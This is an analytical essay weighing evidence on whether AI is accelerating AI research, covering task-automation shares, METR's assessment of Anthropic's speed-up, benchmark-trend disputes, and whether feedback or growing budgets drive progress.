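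A sample of work records is also a poor guide to which tasks matter most. Choosing which experiment deserves a month of computing may take one conversation and matter more than a hundred routine tasks. AI also changes which tasks people do. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, a participant calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for this reason. If engineers ask AI for fifty extra charts because charts now take little effort, the AI share of tasks rises while the research barely advances.

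The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is partly due to where the scale sets the threshold for "led". If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement would have moved them past it together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the series to near-full automation by the end of 2027. That projection holds only if the remaining tasks are no harder than those already past the threshold.

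Some evidence suggests that the research tasks AI has not yet taken over are harder to automate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. Benchmarks mostly test work that a computer can check, and AI is taking over that work first.

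The share of code AI writes is higher than the share of work it leads, and is a weaker guide to fS. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very little value.

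According to a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, useful code output can at most double if people used to spend half their time on work other than coding and that work is a strict bottleneck. Any further output is code people wanted only because it was easy to produce, such as prototypes of product ideas that they test and drop.

### Chips and the wider economy

There is much less evidence on automation in chip research, although chip research has the largest weight in the explosion condition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites AlphaChip as its example of AI helping with chip design but doesn't give the share of the sector's research that is automated. Chip makers could estimate this share by grading a sample of their tasks, as Anthropic did, with separate grades for design and factory work.

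Spending on AI gives a rough idea of how much of goods production is automated. World wages are around 50 trillion dollars a year, so AI would be doing 1 percent of labour's tasks when customers paid about 500 billion dollars a year for its work. It would be doing 5 percent, the figure in the six-year scenario, when they paid about 2.6 trillion, which is far more than AI companies earn. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that competition from open-source models can keep the price of AI below its value, so revenue may understate how much work AI does.

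National output is another check. At the starting growth rates in the paper's simulation, giving AI 1 percent of the tasks in goods production immediately adds about 0.9 percentage points to yearly output growth, and after five years output is more than 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A gap that large should eventually show up in productivity statistics. If spending on AI reached 1 percent of labour income and productivity growth did not respond, that would count against the model's assumption that AI labour keeps a fixed weight however abundant it becomes.

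### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence of acceleration is METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

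The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

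*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80 percent figure. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

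Estimates of how much benchmark progress has sped up depend heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's own estimates. If the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it is at Opus 4.6, one model later, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points above its predecessor after two months. Mythos appears to belong to a new and larger class of models, so some of that gain may come from size and may not be repeated.

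The writer Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of the claimed acceleration, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive jump for Mythos Preview. According to the same analysis of Mythos Preview, the conversion, which Naam did with Claude's help, may be unreliable because at least one older model's score doesn't match the public figure, though most of the others do. Naam's objection is still reasonable, since a company may tune its models to the tests it uses internally.

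Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including the latest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a milder acceleration also fits the data quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

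*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, raises a different objection: Anthropic may have recently received a one-time benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Epoch AI also links the industry-wide acceleration of April 2024 to reasoning models.

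This explanation fits the public data about as well as METR's, and it also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The two explanations differ in their predictions. A late benefit from reinforcement learning would give Anthropic a steady new slope, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would make the slope keep rising, both there and at other companies that automate their research.

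### What a doubled pace implies

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards in steps from the pace of progress to the speedup of researchers. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each contributes half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

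Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two combine in Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

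The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers to such questions. Estimates of the speed-up needed to double progress also vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about fivefold and cites an AI Futures Project model that implies about eightfold. Anthropic had earlier said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff were then reporting, or about fortyfold. If that is right, a twelvefold speed-up can't account for a doubling.

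A labour speed-up also implies a value for fS if we know how much AI labour each researcher has. The next table shows the fS implied by a tenfold speed-up in the task version of the model, with an elasticity of 1 and equally important tasks. These results are not Cotra's or the paper's.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | fS implied by a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 36% |
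| 1,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 20% |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one frontier developer's computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. This suggests a ratio of 1,000 or more and an fS of 25 percent or less. But the estimate assumes that AI is at expert level and that the company uses all its computing for research labour. Neither is true yet, so the ratio is lower and fS could be well above 25 percent.

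Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company will treat it as met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

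An AI company can reach that threshold, which concerns speed, well before the economy meets the explosion condition, which concerns feedback.

### Feedback or bigger budgets

AI companies have been adding staff and computing so quickly that progress could accelerate even with weak feedback. The table below separates the effect of this growth from that of feedback, for software research alone. It assumes returns of 1, staff growing 2.4-fold a year and computing for AI researchers doubling every seven months. The growth rates are continuous, long-run rates worked out from the model's equations. In the middle column, the number of AI researchers grows only because the company buys more computing. In the last column, better software also increases their number.

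| AI's share of software research | Software growth from larger budgets alone | Software growth with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 26% | 96% | 130% |
| 42% | 101% | 174% |

At 42 percent automation, software improves about twice as fast as it would without AI, and most of the increase comes from feedback. The software loop is still less than half as strong as it would need to be to cause an explosion on its own. If growth in computing slowed to 20 percent a year and growth in staff to 10 percent, software growth would eventually drop from 174 percent to about 24 percent. A loop below that threshold multiplies growth in the budget, so it can't keep up the pace when the budget stops growing.

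The clearest sign of a loop above the threshold would therefore be progress that keeps accelerating while staff and computing grow slowly. Nobody can observe this during an investment boom, when both grow quickly. The next best test is to subtract the contribution of inputs, as METR tried to do with training compute, and see whether the remainder keeps growing from one generation of models to the next.

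Timing can also help show whether feedback or budgets are the cause. Using a new model in research can only improve later models, so using Mythos can't have caused the jump at Mythos. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before using a model improves its successors. If feedback is the cause, the trend should steepen some months after a company starts using a much better model internally, and steepen more at companies that rely on AI more. If budgets are the cause, the trend should steepen after companies buy more computing power.

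An industry's total revenue can grow faster each year even when every company in it grows at a steady rate. Todd finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies, which helps pay for computing, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. This acceleration could be the start of an explosion in the economic loop, but it could also come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. In an invented example, one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.
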